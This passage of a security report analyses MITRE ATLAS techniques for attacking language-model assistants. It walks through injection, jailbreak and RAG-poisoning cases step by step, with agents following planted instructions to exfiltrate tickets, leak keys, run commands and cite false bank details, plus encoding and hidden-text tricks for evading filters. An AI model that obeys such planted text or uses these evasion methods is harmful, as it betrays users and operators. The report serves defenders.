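Prompt crafting is the work an attacker does before sending anything. They use what they know about the target to write a prompt that gets past its defences, then revise it until it works consistently. Rehberger grouped the methods known at the time into four: telling the model to ignore its instructions, accepting those instructions and adding to them, confusing the model with encodings and changes of language, and using software to search for a wording automatically. Adding to the instructions is probably harder to filter than telling the model to ignore them, since the addition can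 look like part of the task.

This technique is the only one of the six that MITRE rates as realized, though it uses the label loosely. MITRE applies it to Skynet and to a campaign in which, according to Anthropic, three Chinese AI companies sent its Claude models more than 16 million queries to train their own models on the answers. The companies put effort into writing their prompts, but they weren't injecting instructions into someone else's system. The rating therefore shows only that real attackers write prompts with care.

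The 2023 entry on indirect injection already mentions one form of obfuscation, that the user may be unable to see the text. The 2025 entry gives the methods and also covers evading the filters that check text before it reaches a model, which takes different methods from hiding text from a user.

An attacker can hide text from a person by making it tiny, giving it the colour of the background or putting it in a part of the web page that the browser doesn't display. This works because software that collects text for a model usually discards the formatting, so a sentence in a font of size zero reaches the model as ordinary text. Pillar Security's researchers used invisible Unicode characters, which didn't show up in code editors or on the GitHub screen where developers approve changes. Attackers can also hide instructions in an image's pixels or in a file's metadata, such as the camera details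 stored with a photograph.

An attacker can hide text from a filter by encoding it with a simple scheme such as base64 or rot13, which rewrites it as other characters. A filter that looks for suspicious words finds none, and a person who has to approve the action sees gibberish, but a capable model can decode the text or pass it to a program that will. In October 2024, HiddenLayer used a PDF containing an encoded command to delete the user's files. Anthropic's Claude, running as an agent that could operate a computer, executed the command.

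A defender can find much of the text hidden from human readers by comparing what a person sees with what the model receives. GitHub's warning about hidden characters partly serves this purpose. Encoding is harder to deal with because people have many legitimate reasons to put encoded text in a file.

#### Two ways in: web pages and public-facing applications

Drive-by compromise comes from ATT&CK, where it means infecting someone's machine when they visit a website. The ATLAS version also covers injections. The Bing Chat exercise closely fits this description, but MITRE has not labeled it as drive-by compromise, although it later added the label for obfuscation. MITRE lists ordinary company IT as the only platform for drive-by compromise, so a search for entries on generative or agentic AI will miss it.

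In prompt infiltration, the attacker gets a prompt into the victim's systems through a channel the victim has opened to the public, such as a help desk, email or shared documents. MITRE includes images and scanned invoices, since many systems convert them to text. The prompt may then remain in the victim's systems for a long time and affect several people and AI tools.

In June 2025, Cato Networks demonstrated prompt injection in a proof of concept on Jira Service Management, Atlassian's software for handling support requests. Atlassian offers an MCP server that lets an AI model read and answer tickets.

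1. The researchers used a search engine to find organisations with public support portals.
2. They wrote a prompt asking for the details of all other tickets, to be posted as a reply to their own.
3. They opened an ordinary ticket on the portal and put the prompt in it.
4. A support engineer, following the usual routine, asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to help resolve the ticket. Claude read the ticket through the MCP server and followed the prompt.
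5. Claude collected the other tickets and posted their details as a reply, which the researchers could read on the portal.

The researchers never logged in to the company's internal system. They had permission only to open a ticket and read the replies, while the engineer's assistant had permission to read everything else. Each permission was reasonable on its own, but the injected prompt let the researchers use the assistant's access to steal data, which they retrieved through the same public page where they had submitted the prompt. Other entries cover what an agent can do with its tools after an injection.

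MITRE labels the Jira case indirect because an engineer asked for help. If the company had set up an agent to answer new tickets automatically, the same ticket would have been a triggered injection. The infiltration entry would apply either way, since it concerns where the text came in.

Drive-by compromise and prompt infiltration overlap because both deliver an injection by leaving text where a model will read it. MITRE distinguished them in a July 2026 revision of a related entry, on poisoning the data that an agent's tools read. Text that enters through a public-facing application under the victim's control may count as infiltration, and text fetched directly from a website under the attacker's control may count as drive-by compromise. This distinction doesn't cover a comment on a social media site that neither the victim nor the attacker controls, and MITRE notes that the instructions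 in the Bing Chat attack could have been on such a site.

MITRE also now applies the infiltration label to MathGPT, where it fits badly. The entry covers text that an AI will take in later, but Stumpp's prompts took effect immediately. In March 2026, MITRE recorded a similar exercise, in which academic researchers typed prompts into public applications to make them run code, under the older entry Exploit Public-Facing Application. Counting cases by label is therefore unreliable for this pair of labels too.

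#### Delayed execution: the Gemini case

MITRE recommends restricting an agent's tools once untrusted text is in its context. Google had a version of this restriction in Gemini by early 2024. If untrusted text entered the conversation, Gemini could not use tools that reached sensitive information in the same turn (one user message and the model's response).

In February 2024, Embrace the Red bypassed a Gemini control that applied only to the first turn. The researcher sent the victim a long email with instructions for Gemini to wait for the victim's next request, then look for a certain document in the victim's Google Drive. The victim asked Gemini to summarise the email, and on the next request Gemini searched the Drive and put the document's contents into the chat.

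The recorded steps end with a private document displayed on its owner's screen. The exercise showed that the control failed, but the attacker would still have needed a way to get the document out.

The email was still in the conversation on the second turn, so a restriction that lasted as long as untrusted text remained in the context would have blocked the search. MITRE's recommendation can be read that way, although it doesn't specify how long the limits should last. But after a user asked about one outside email, the assistant would need approval for any later tool use in that conversation, and people who see approval requests all day tend to stop reading them.

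Eighteen months later, in August 2025, the security company SafeBreach demonstrated a related attack on Gemini by putting instructions in the titles of calendar invitations. Gemini read them when the victim asked about upcoming events, then acted on them after the victim's next reply, even if that was only a thank-you. Depending on what the victim had connected, Gemini would delete appointments or operate lights and windows at home. It is unclear from the case study whether Google had changed the 2024 control in the meantime, so comparing the two exercises doesn't establish whether that defence had improved.

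Delayed execution is easy to confuse with triggered injection because both involve waiting for an event. In a triggered injection, the event causes the model to read the text or act on it, whereas in delayed execution the model has already read the text, which names a later event. The two can be very similar. In the SafeBreach attack, the victim's question brought the text into the context, and the victim's reply set it off.

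#### Bait for agents that use a computer

Some agents operate a computer by looking at the screen, moving the pointer and typing. AI Agent Clickbait covers web pages designed to make such an agent click a button, copy some code or go to another page.

The case study is an Embrace the Red exercise from May 2025, which MITRE added to the catalogue in March 2026. It adapts ClickFix, a trick in which criminals persuade people to copy and run a malicious command. The researcher had ChatGPT generate most of a website addressed to computers, with a button for instructions. A user asked Claude, running as a computer-using agent, to visit the site. Claude clicked the button, and a script on the page copied a command to the clipboard. Claude then followed the page's instructions to open a terminal (a window for typing commands), paste the command and run it. The command only opened the calculator,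 but the same method could have run any command.

Everything on this page could be visible, and the attack faced no filter or human reviewer. The bait worked because an agent of this kind must constantly follow on-screen steps, such as logging in or accepting a cookie notice, and had no reliable way to tell a website's normal steps from a trap. MITRE gives the same visit three labels in succession: drive-by compromise when the agent loads the page, clickbait when the button attracts it, and indirect injection when it follows the steps. Of the three, clickbait adds the least to the 2023 entry, because a page whose content is used to manipulate an agent is already an indirect injection. It does draw attention to buttons and layout, which a defender who thinks of injection as hidden sentences might overlook.

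### Resistance in current models

ATLAS can't show how often prompt injection succeeds against current models. Its case studies record successful attacks, with rare exceptions such as Skynet, and almost never give the number of attempts or how many models resisted the attack. Success rates are available in public benchmarks and in system cards, the reports on testing that developers publish with new models.

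Attack success rates depend heavily on the number of attempts. Suppose that an injection works once in a hundred tries and that each try is independent. The chance that at least one of *n* tries succeeds is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 1% for a single email but about 63% for a hundred. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who revises the prompt after each failure may do better. Tests of a model alone are a poor guide to attacks on a product with filters and approval steps, and tests with a fixed list of old prompts are a poor guide to attackers who write new ones.

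The catalogue shows that injections were still succeeding in 2026, including against products from large developers. Besides HiddenLayer's takeover of OpenClaw in February, MITRE records two exercises by Microsoft's Defender security research team.

One, published in May, concerned Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's framework for building agents. A search tool in the framework ran part of its input as code, so an attacker could take over the agent's host machine with a single injected prompt. The weakness resembles the one in MathGPT more than three years earlier, where a program also ran text that came from a model.

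The other, published in June, concerned a version of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code that responds to activity in software projects on GitHub. The researchers put a prompt, presented as a compliance review, into project content that the agent would read. The prompt led Claude to read a secret key from its own settings and print it without the recognisable first few characters, which got the key past both Claude's tendency to refuse and GitHub's scanner for leaked secrets. The researchers ran the attack in a lab, on a workflow they had set up themselves. They reported the problem on 29 April 2026, and Anthropic responded on 5 May by blocking the agent's file-reading tool from the sensitive files.

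That repair limited what a successful injection could reach but did not make Claude better at recognising one, and the same is true of most fixes in these cases. The pattern goes back to 2023. That November, Rehberger listed seven AI products with a leak that let injected prompts send data out through images. Six had fixed it, while OpenAI had declined to fix it in ChatGPT. Those figures are now out of date, and they covered only one way of sending data out, not the injections themselves. For injection itself, Rehberger recommended in his slides filters, a second model to check the text, and as few permissions as possible, but warned that "There is no discrete deterministic solution" and that there might never be one.

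None of the 2026 cases contradicts that, and they don't show that models have failed to improve. Researchers publish the attacks that work, so a model that resisted 99 prompts and followed the hundredth would appear in ATLAS only for the hundredth. For someone deploying an agent, though, the repairs are a better guide than the attacks. Microsoft and Anthropic know these systems well, and in both cases they fixed a weakness in a tool.

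D3FEND, a separate MITRE catalogue, matches defensive techniques to attacks through the files, processes and other digital objects that an attack touches. In a version of its prompt injection page that already included the triggered form, MITRE had not defined any such objects and invited readers to contribute some, so D3FEND had no basis for matching a defence to the attack.

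## Jailbreaks, system prompt extraction and data leakage

A jailbreak gets a model to produce something its safety training or filters should withhold, such as abusive images or help with a crime. MITRE's entry for it, LLM Jailbreak (AML.T0054), dates from October 2023, as do the entries for extracting a system prompt and for leaking data.

### Whose rule the attack breaks

People often use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" interchangeably, and attackers use many of the same wording tricks for both. A practical test is whose rule the model has broken. In a jailbreak, the model breaks the safety rules of its provider, the company that trained it or runs it as a service. In a prompt injection, it follows someone else's instructions instead of the operator's or user's. MITRE doesn't set out this test, but it fits the current definition of a jailbreak, which concerns "outputs the model is intended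 to withhold".

In 2024, Zenity used an email to make Microsoft 365 Copilot give out a false account number. The attack was a prompt injection without a jailbreak. The email was written to look like a late addition to Copilot's instructions, and Copilot broke no safety rule by following it. Copilot routinely finds account numbers in emails and cites the source, so a filter for dangerous content would have found nothing to flag.

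HiddenLayer's October 2024 attack on Claude combined a prompt injection with a jailbreak. The injection was an instruction in a PDF to run a disguised command that deleted the user's files. The jailbreak was a claim in the same PDF that Claude was in a virtual environment for testing dangerous commands. The researchers added this claim because Claude's safeguards should have stopped it from running the command. The attack would have been only a jailbreak if the user had typed the same text, and only an injection if the PDF had instead told Claude to rename a file.

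The criminal group Storm-2139 carried out a jailbreak without injection, meaning that the people who wanted the output typed the prompts themselves and nobody planted text for the model to find. The group used Microsoft customers' credentials scraped from public sources to get into the Azure OpenAI Service, then sold access to others. When the filters blocked a prompt, the criminals reworded it and tried again. The buyers made abusive images, including non-consensual intimate images of celebrities.

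Cases like this are rare in ATLAS. Of the 44 most recent case studies (AML.CS0024 to AML.CS0067), MITRE applies the jailbreak label to eight. Storm-2139 is the only one of these without an injection label too, and the only one in which real attackers, not researchers, did the jailbreaking. ATLAS mostly collects attacks on organisations' systems, and a person getting a chatbot to produce forbidden text at home may not seem like such an attack.

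Some of MITRE's jailbreak labels are hard to reconcile with the test. In SafeBreach's exercise on Gemini, MITRE applies the label to a step in which Gemini gave the victim either toxic content or promotions that the attacker had chosen. Toxic content presumably breaks Google's safety rules, but an unwanted promotion probably doesn't, so the promotions look like injection without a jailbreak. In another exercise, ChatGPT was restricted from constructing web addresses, so researchers gave it a list of ready-made ones. MITRE calls this a jailbreak too, although ChatGPT arguably followed the rule, which was too narrow.

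Operators also set their own rules. Suppose a bank bars its assistant from discussing competitors and a customer talks it into doing so. Under the test above, this is a direct injection because the bank set the rule. But MITRE includes getting past "guardrails" in its definition of a jailbreak and doesn't specify whose guardrails, so an analyst could defend either label.

The distinction between jailbreaks and injections matters most when choosing defences. Training a model to refuse harmful requests helps against jailbreaks but does much less against injections. A model that never produces forbidden content could still follow an injected instruction to email a customer list to a stranger, because it is allowed to email lists.

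### How the jailbreak entry grew

A November 2024 copy of ATLAS in MISP, an open-source platform for sharing threat data, probably preserves the original wording of MITRE's jailbreak definition. MITRE defined a jailbreak as a carefully crafted prompt injection that puts a model into a state where it will "freely respond to any user input". MITRE has since dropped the requirements that a jailbreak be a prompt injection and that it make the model answer everything. Under the current text, getting one forbidden answer counts as a jailbreak, even if the model refuses the next request.

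MITRE last edited the entry on 27 May 2026. It now cites 14 sources and covers three quite different kinds of method.

The first way to jailbreak a model is to write prompts by hand, for which MITRE lists nine common strategies. Some give the model a different role or put the request inside a story. Others disguise the request with an encoding or another language, or present compliance as necessary for the user's main task. One spreads the request over several messages, each going slightly further than the last, so a filter that checks messages one at a time may not flag any of them. Attackers revise a prompt until it works and often publish the result. Providers then update their safeguards, so a published prompt may not work for long.

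In automated search, a program revises the prompt. Some programs automate the manual strategies. Others adjust a string of word fragments directly, which can produce text that means nothing to a person but still gets an answer from the model. In a black-box search, the attacker can only send queries and read the replies, which is enough to attack a commercial service. In a white-box search, the attacker has the model's weights and can use them to guide the search.

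The last kind changes the model itself. An attacker with a copy of the weights can train it further until it stops refusing, edit particular weights, or add an adapter, which is a small set of extra weights. They can also remove any separate filter that came with the model. MITRE's sources include the 2023 paper *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*. People share altered models on public sites such as Hugging Face, so most users of this method don't need to know how it works. In 2024, when the entry still covered only prompts, Standard Chartered described the removal of safety training.

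| Method | What the attacker needs | What the provider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts written by hand | An account and some patience | Watch for attempts, suspend accounts, train the model to resist |
| Automated search | An account and software, or a model's weights | Limit queries and look for patterns in them |
| Changes to the weights | A downloadable or stolen model | Very little once the attacker has a copy |

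The attacker gets the same thing in each case, so keeping all these methods in one entry lets a team look in one place to see what its model might be made to produce. MITRE can also add a new method without assigning a new number, which helps because methods change every few months.

Because the entry has one maturity rating for three kinds of evidence, readers can't tell from the rating which methods real attackers have used. MITRE rates the entry as realized, and Storm-2139 supports that for prompts written by hand. None of the eight recent cases involves altered weights, but attackers may still use them, since a person running an altered model on their own computer leaves nothing for anyone to report.

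The single entry is also awkward for operators because their risks differ. A company that rents access to a hosted model has little reason to worry about its customers altering the weights, while one that downloads an open model should check whether someone has already altered them. MITRE divided prompt injection into three sub-techniques, and dividing this entry in a similar way would probably help more, because its methods need different defences.

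### How well safeguards hold in recent cases

ATLAS does not include success rates for jailbreaks or prompt injection, but its case studies describe the steps that led to successful attacks. In several of them, safeguards stopped an early attempt but not a later one.

In the exercise that MITRE added in March 2026, academic researchers asked agents in public applications to run code. When some of the agents refused, the researchers used what MITRE calls "lightweight jailbreaking strategies" to get past the refusals. In another exercise, researchers used Grok and Microsoft Copilot to relay commands to malware on a victim's machine. When the safeguards blocked some of their prompts, the researchers encoded the data to look like meaningless characters.

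Two cases from 2026 used more specific tricks. HiddenLayer's web page for OpenClaw included text that imitated the model's internal reasoning, as if it had already decided to run the command. In Microsoft's exercise on Claude Code, the model's safeguards covered a secret key in its usual form but not a slightly altered version.

A refusal is therefore weak protection when the attacker can retry freely. It does mean that an attack takes more effort, which may be enough to stop some attackers. The best measure of progress would be how many attempts or hours of skilled work a jailbreak takes now compared with 2023, but ATLAS case studies have no field for either. The cases show that determined researchers could still get past safeguards on major products in 2026, but not whether it had become harder.

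### Extracting the system prompt

A competitor might want to steal and copy an operator's system prompt because a good one takes work to write. The prompt also describes what the assistant can do and what it must refuse, which helps an attacker plan the next step.

ATLAS now has separate entries for the two motives. Extract LLM System Prompt (AML.T0056), still called LLM Meta Prompt Extraction in November 2024, originally covered both but now mentions only intellectual property. System Prompt (AML.T0069.002), a sub-technique added in March 2025, covers the other motive.

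| | Extract LLM System Prompt (AML.T0056) | System Prompt (AML.T0069.002) |
|---|---|---|
| Created | 25 October 2023 | 12 March 2025 |
| How the attacker gets the prompt | Prompt injection, or a configuration file | Interacting with the model, or a configuration file |
| Why they want it | It is valuable intellectual property | To learn what the system can do and get round its guardrails |
| Use in the 44 most recent case studies | None | One |

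The one case concerns ClawdBot, the agent later renamed OpenClaw. A researcher found hundreds of its control panels exposed on the internet and got into some through a misconfiguration. The researcher then asked an agent to display the file containing its system prompt, and it did. MITRE labels this step AML.T0069.002, but the description of AML.T0056 fits just as well, since the researcher used a prompt to obtain the contents of a configuration file.

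The two entries differ only in the attacker's goal, which a defender usually can't see. Someone who asks a chatbot for its instructions may be a competitor, an attacker or a curious customer, and anyone who succeeds gets both the text and the knowledge in it. A team that records such attempts by ATLAS number would do best to search for both numbers, especially because their maturity ratings conflict.

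The parent of the newer entry, Discover LLM System Information (AML.T0069), is broader. It also covers two smaller pieces of information that an attacker can use without ever seeing the full prompt:

- Special Character Sets (AML.T0069.000) covers the markers that separate one part of the context from another, such as a retrieved document from the user's question.
- System Instruction Keywords (AML.T0069.001) covers words with a special meaning to the model, such as the names of functions it can call.

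Zenity's researchers used both in their attack on Copilot. They questioned Copilot and learned from its answers how it marked the start of a document excerpt, what its search function was called and what name it used for emails. They put the excerpt marker in their email so that Copilot would read the false bank details as part of a real document. They used the two names to tell Copilot to rely on this email alone and ignore the other search results.

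An attacker may be able to learn an open-source agent's configuration without querying the model. HiddenLayer's researchers got OpenClaw's configuration files from its public code repository. Operators should therefore assume that outsiders can learn the markers and probably the system prompt too. Putting a password in a system prompt is a more serious mistake than letting the prompt leak. If operators keep passwords where the model can't read them, a leaked prompt won't reveal them.

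A model asked for its system prompt can produce a plausible but false one, so a single answer is weak evidence unless the attacker can reproduce it or compare it with a file, as in the ClawdBot case.

### Data leakage

LLM Data Leakage (AML.T0057) covers prompts that make a model reveal private or proprietary information. MITRE names three possible sources of this information, each needing a different defence. If it comes from the training data, only whoever trains the model can remove it. If it comes from a connected system, such as a mailbox, the operator can limit what the model may read. If it comes from other users, the operator has to keep their sessions and stored data apart.

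ATLAS already had entries for extracting training data from a model statistically. In one, an attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data. In another, the attacker reconstructs data from the confidence scores a model returns with its answers. Both apply to models that produce no text, such as image classifiers. Data leakage is simpler, because the attacker asks for the information in words and the model includes it in its answer.

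Only two of the 44 recent cases have this label. In the Morris II exercise, a malicious email made an assistant put email addresses and phone numbers into the replies it drafted. In the Claude Code exercise, the leaked data was the secret key.

Many more cases involve a model disclosing something private, but MITRE now tends to file them under narrower entries. For example, PromptArmor's researchers planted a message that made Slack AI reveal a user's key through a link. MITRE used one entry for finding the key and another for sending it out through the link. The older entry is still useful as a general name for the problem, but counting only the cases filed under it greatly understates how often models leak data.

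The entry also requires an attacker. If an employee innocently asks an assistant about salaries and it quotes a confidential file, the company may regard that as a leak, but the entry does not cover it because nobody crafted a prompt to cause it. The usual remedy in both cases is to give the assistant no more access than the person using it has.

### Guardrails, guidelines and alignment training

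In March 2025 ATLAS added three mitigations for generative AI that apply to all of these attacks: guardrails, which are software around the model; guidelines, which are text given to the model; and alignment training, which changes the model itself.

#### Guardrails (AML.M0020)

A guardrail checks a model's inputs or outputs and can block or alter them. It may be a simple rule, such as a search for text in the format of a card number, or a second model that judges whether an answer is safe. An older version of MITRE's entry on guardrails, which PromptRiskDB preserves, placed them between the model and the output users see. By July 2026, MITRE had extended the entry to cover guardrails on retrieved documents and agents' tool calls.

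Guardrails are the only one of the three mitigations that doesn't depend on the model following its instructions. A rule that blocks answers containing a certain password works even after a jailbreak has succeeded. But a rule can only match what its developers anticipated, which is why GitHub's scanner missed the altered key in the Claude Code exercise.

Guardrails that use a model are more flexible, but attackers can deceive them as well. In EchoLeak, Aim's researchers worded their email to Copilot's user like ordinary business correspondence so that Microsoft's prompt injection classifier would pass it. Stricter settings would catch more of these emails but also block more genuine ones, a significant drawback for a product meant to read business correspondence.

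#### Guidelines (AML.M0021)

Guidelines are instructions to the model, usually in the system prompt, to do things such as stay on one subject, keep the system prompt secret or treat outside content as untrusted. They don't intercept the user's input, and the model may not follow them. The older wording on PromptRiskDB made them sound like a filter because it described them as controls "placed between" the user's input and the model.

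Protective instructions in the system prompt take little effort to add, and they probably prevent a good deal of accidental misbehaviour and some casual attacks. They are least reliable against someone who deliberately tries to override them, as in jailbreaks and prompt injections. An instruction to keep the system prompt secret is also part of that prompt, so anyone who extracts the prompt learns what the operator wanted to hide.

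Operators need to test guidelines because small changes in wording can affect how well they work. *Automating Generative AI Guidelines* (Wilson, 2025) argues for automated tests against prompt injection during development. These tests would at least show when a new version of a prompt resists known attacks less well than the old one. MITRE also recommends testing guidelines and updating them as new injection techniques appear.

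#### Alignment training (AML.M0022)

Alignment training teaches a model to behave in line with a set of values or policies. In one common method, people or another model rate its answers and training favours the ones with better ratings. In another, the model learns from examples of good answers. For agents, MITRE adds training on correct use of tools and on keeping to the assigned task. (The file dates the latest edit to July 2025, probably a slip for 2026, because the text cites papers from May and June of that year.)

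Training is the main defence against jailbreaks by prompt. It can produce refusals in situations that nobody wrote a rule for, and these remain part of the model wherever it is deployed, even if an operator adds no filters. Its effect on injections depends on what the training covers. Teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests won't stop it from following an instruction in an email to quote the wrong bank account, but teaching it to stay within the user's task might.

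Further training can also undo a model's safety training. An attacker may do this deliberately, but a company can do it by accident when it adapts a model to its own work, a risk that PromptRiskDB's older copy of the entry already mentions. MITRE advises testing an adapted model for safety again, since the original developer's results may no longer apply. This does not help against someone who removes the safety training on purpose and runs the model at home with only the guidelines and guardrails they choose to keep.

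## Poisoning the documents an assistant retrieves

An attacker who can add a document to the collection an assistant searches can influence its answers without interacting with it. MITRE calls this RAG Poisoning (AML.T0070). The assistant may retrieve the document whenever someone asks a question that matches it, so a single planted text can affect many people over a long time. It may contain a prompt injection, but a false account number or an invented policy can be enough if the assistant repeats it.

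### How an assistant finds a passage

To build the index, software splits each document into passages. An embedding model, separate from the model that writes the answers, then turns each passage into a list of numbers called a vector. The same embedding model turns each question into a vector, and the software retrieves a set number (usually called *k*) of passages whose vectors are closest to the question's.

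A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For a question *q* and a passage *p*, it is

cos(*q*, *p*) = (*q* · *p*) / (|*q*| |*p*|)

The top line multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds the results, and the bottom line divides by their lengths. A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means the texts have little in common. Real vectors contain many numbers, between 384 and 1,024 in the embedding models that Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) tested in *Here Comes The AI Worm*.

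Suppose an employee asks for the bank details of a supplier called Harlow. The invented vectors below have only three numbers each, and all have length 1, so the similarity of two vectors is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers.

| Text | Vector | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| The employee's question | (0.60, 0.80, 0.00) | |
| Planted email that repeats the question and gives the attacker's account | (0.48, 0.80, 0.36) | 0.93 |
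| Contract page with Harlow's real account, delivery times and warranty terms | (0.64, 0.48, 0.60) | 0.77 |
| Canteen menu | (0.00, 0.28, 0.96) | 0.22 |

For the planted email, the sum is 0.60 × 0.48 + 0.80 × 0.80 + 0.00 × 0.36 = 0.928. The email outranks the contract page because all of its text concerns the question, while the contract page also covers other matters. The calculation does not depend on who wrote a passage or whether it is true. The model receives only the attacker's account number if *k* is 1, but if *k* is 2 it receives both numbers and has to choose between them.

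### The two conditions for a successful attack

*Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a 2026 review, sets out two conditions that a poisoning attack has to meet. The retrieval condition is that the planted text ranks among the top *k* results for the target question. The generation condition is that, once in the context, it changes the answer. The chance of success is therefore a product:

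P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(answer changed, given retrieved)

If the software retrieves a planted text for 80% of the relevant questions, and the text changes the answer in half of those cases, the attack succeeds 40% of the time. A defender can lower either rate. Legitimate documents also reduce both, because they compete with the planted text for a place in the context and then contradict it there. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) includes this difficulty in its definition of success.

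An attacker can meet the generation condition with a believable false statement or with instructions to the model. A model that ignored every instruction in retrieved text would still repeat the false statement, because RAG is meant to repeat what the documents say. A filter that looks for commands would also miss a false account number. RAG poisoning is therefore broader than indirect prompt injection, although the best-known exercises use both.

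### The entries, from finding the index to stealing passwords

Six ATLAS entries cover an attack on a RAG system from start to finish. MITRE created the first five in March 2025 and the sixth in September 2025, and rates all six as demonstrated.

In Gather RAG-Indexed Targets (AML.T0064), the attacker finds out which sources the assistant searches. Public documentation may list them, or the assistant may refer to them in its answers. These references help users check the answers, but they can also show an attacker where to put a document.

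In Retrieval Content Crafting (AML.T0066), an attacker writes text that an assistant will retrieve when a user asks a particular question. The attacker has to guess the question, which is sometimes easy. For example, someone about to pay a supplier will probably ask for its bank details. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes methods for questions that are harder to predict. One groups likely questions and writes a small set of texts to cover them. Another simulates the questions different types of user might ask.

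The attacker then has to get the text into the index, which is the RAG Poisoning step. The attacker may break into the database, but can often add the text through the channels that normally feed it. Anyone can send email to an inbox, and hundreds of people may be able to edit a shared wiki. MITRE classes this step as persistence in the Copilot and Slack exercises described below, because the text can keep working until someone removes it.

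False RAG Entry Injection (AML.T0071) exploits how the software presents search results to the model. The attacker formats part of a planted document to look like a separate result. For example, the index may hold one email, but the model seems to receive an email and a file. According to MITRE, this gets past tools that monitor the data and makes the false file hard to delete. An administrator who looks for the file won't find one and has to trace the email that contains it. The attacker may also be able to give the false file a title, an author and a date.

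An attacker can also influence how trustworthy the answer looks. LLM Trusted Output Components Manipulation (AML.T0067) covers an answer's tone, links, suggested next steps and details about documents. Its one sub-technique, Citations (AML.T0067.000), covers wrong citations, invented citations, and correct citations to a document the attacker supplied. A program that checks whether a cited document exists and supports the answer could catch many wrong and invented citations, but it would approve a correct citation to a planted document.

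In RAG Credential Harvesting (AML.T0082), an attacker with access to the assistant asks it for passwords and keys that people left in internal documents and the software indexed. The attacker doesn't need to plant anything. The files may already have been readable, but the attacker no longer has to know where to look. Removing credentials before indexing is a better fix than telling the model to keep them secret, for the same reason that operators shouldn't put passwords in a system prompt.

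### Zenity's attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot

Most of these entries come from Zenity's August 2024 exercise, in which an email led Copilot to give a false account number for a supplier. The table follows the order of MITRE's case study but combines two discovery steps and omits the routine step of using Copilot itself.

| What happened | ATLAS entry |
|---|---|
| The researchers found that Copilot indexes every email an inbox receives, even if nobody opens it | Gather RAG-Indexed Targets (AML.T0064) |
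| They questioned Copilot to learn how it marks document excerpts and what it calls its search function and emails | Special Character Sets (AML.T0069.000) and System Instruction Keywords (AML.T0069.001) |
| They wrote a passage with the expected question and a false answer | Retrieval Content Crafting (AML.T0066) |
| They wrote instructions for Copilot and refined them by trial and error on a separate copy | LLM Prompt Crafting (AML.T0065) |
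| They emailed the text to someone at the target organisation | Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application (AML.T0093) |
| They disguised the malicious part so that the recipient wouldn't notice it | LLM Prompt Obfuscation (AML.T0068) |
| The email entered the index, where any matching search could retrieve it | RAG Poisoning (AML.T0070) |
| A marker made the false bank details look like an excerpt from a real document | False RAG Entry Injection (AML.T0071) |
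| Copilot followed the instructions in the retrieved email | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect (AML.T0051.001) |
| The instructions made Copilot use this email and disregard its other search results | AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053) |
| They also controlled the reference that Copilot gave for its answer | Citations (AML.T0067.000) |
| The victim might send the payment to the wrong account | Financial harm (AML.T0048.000) |

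The email met the retrieval condition by including the expected question. The instructions addressed the generation condition, particularly the possibility that Copilot would also retrieve a genuine document with the right account number. With only a false statement, an attacker would have had to hope that the model used it instead of the genuine document.

Criminals were emailing false bank details to companies long before AI assistants existed. Usually, the recipient has to open the email and believe it. In this case, the victim didn't need to see the email, and the account number came with a reference from an assistant the company had provided. Confirming new account details by telephone would stop the payment in either case.

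Michael Bargury, Zenity's co-founder, presented the attack at the Black Hat conference. His slides list three things an attacker needs: a way in, control over the instructions, and a way out or another way to cause harm (Bargury, 2024). The way in was an email, and the harm depended on a person making the payment. In *Microsoft's AI Copilot can be weaponized as an 'automated phishing machine'*, Lazzaro (2024) noted that this attack, unlike several others in the talk, did not require an email account the attacker had already taken over. Lazzaro also described the demonstrations as proofs of concept, not evidence that hackers were widely using Copilot this way. Zenity Labs described a victim unknowingly transferring the money, but the payment is hypothetical in MITRE's case study, which doesn't give the number of attempts or how often they worked.

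Microsoft told *The Register* that it was investigating the reports and improving its systems to detect such threats. Microsoft official Phillip Misner told *Wired* that the company appreciated the research and was working with Bargury on the weaknesses. Microsoft did not announce a specific repair in either statement. In the 2025 EchoLeak exercise, an outsider's email again took effect when Copilot retrieved it, so any changes Microsoft had made by then had not completely closed that route.

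### Slack AI and the key in a private channel

In the same month, the security company PromptArmor showed that a planted message could steal a secret its author had no permission to read. Slack AI answers questions from the messages in a company's workspace. It searches the user's private channels and all public channels, including ones the user has never joined. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* describes the attack:

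1. A developer stores an API key, a password that software uses, in a private channel.
2. The attacker, who has an ordinary account in the same workspace, creates a public channel with no other members. A message posted there names the key and tells Slack AI to include its value in the address of a link.
3. The developer asks Slack AI for the key. The search finds both the developer's own message and the attacker's, and puts them in the same context.
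4. Slack AI replies with what looks like an error message and a link for logging in again. If the developer clicks, the key goes to the attacker's server.

MITRE classifies writing the words that name the key as retrieval content crafting, and posting them as RAG poisoning. It counts Slack AI's retrieval of the real key as credential harvesting, even though the key's owner asked for it. The permissions worked as designed, since the developer was entitled to read both messages and the attacker never gained access to the private channel. The usual advice to give an assistant no more access than its user would not have prevented the theft.

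Slack AI cited only the developer's private channel as its source. The attacker's message also didn't appear on the first page of search results, so the developer was unlikely to notice it. In a variant with a plain phishing link, Slack AI did cite the attacker's message, and PromptArmor concluded that the citations were partly random. The attacker hadn't told Slack AI to omit the citation, so citations can mislead users even when nobody has manipulated them. MITRE doesn't apply its citation entry to this case.

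PromptArmor reported the problem on 14 August 2024. Slack replied five days later that the evidence was insufficient and that workspace members are meant to be able to search public channels. This reply addressed permissions, but PromptArmor's complaint was that Slack AI followed instructions in the content it retrieved. The OECD's *Slack AI Vulnerability Exposes Private Channel Data* (2024), an incident record with an AI-generated summary, reports that Slack has since patched the flaw.

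On the day of the report, Slack AI also began to draw on uploaded files and connected drives. PromptArmor had already finished testing, but thought it highly likely that hidden text in a PDF would work too. The attacker then wouldn't need an account, only an employee who downloaded the file and shared it in Slack.

### Morris II, a worm for email assistants

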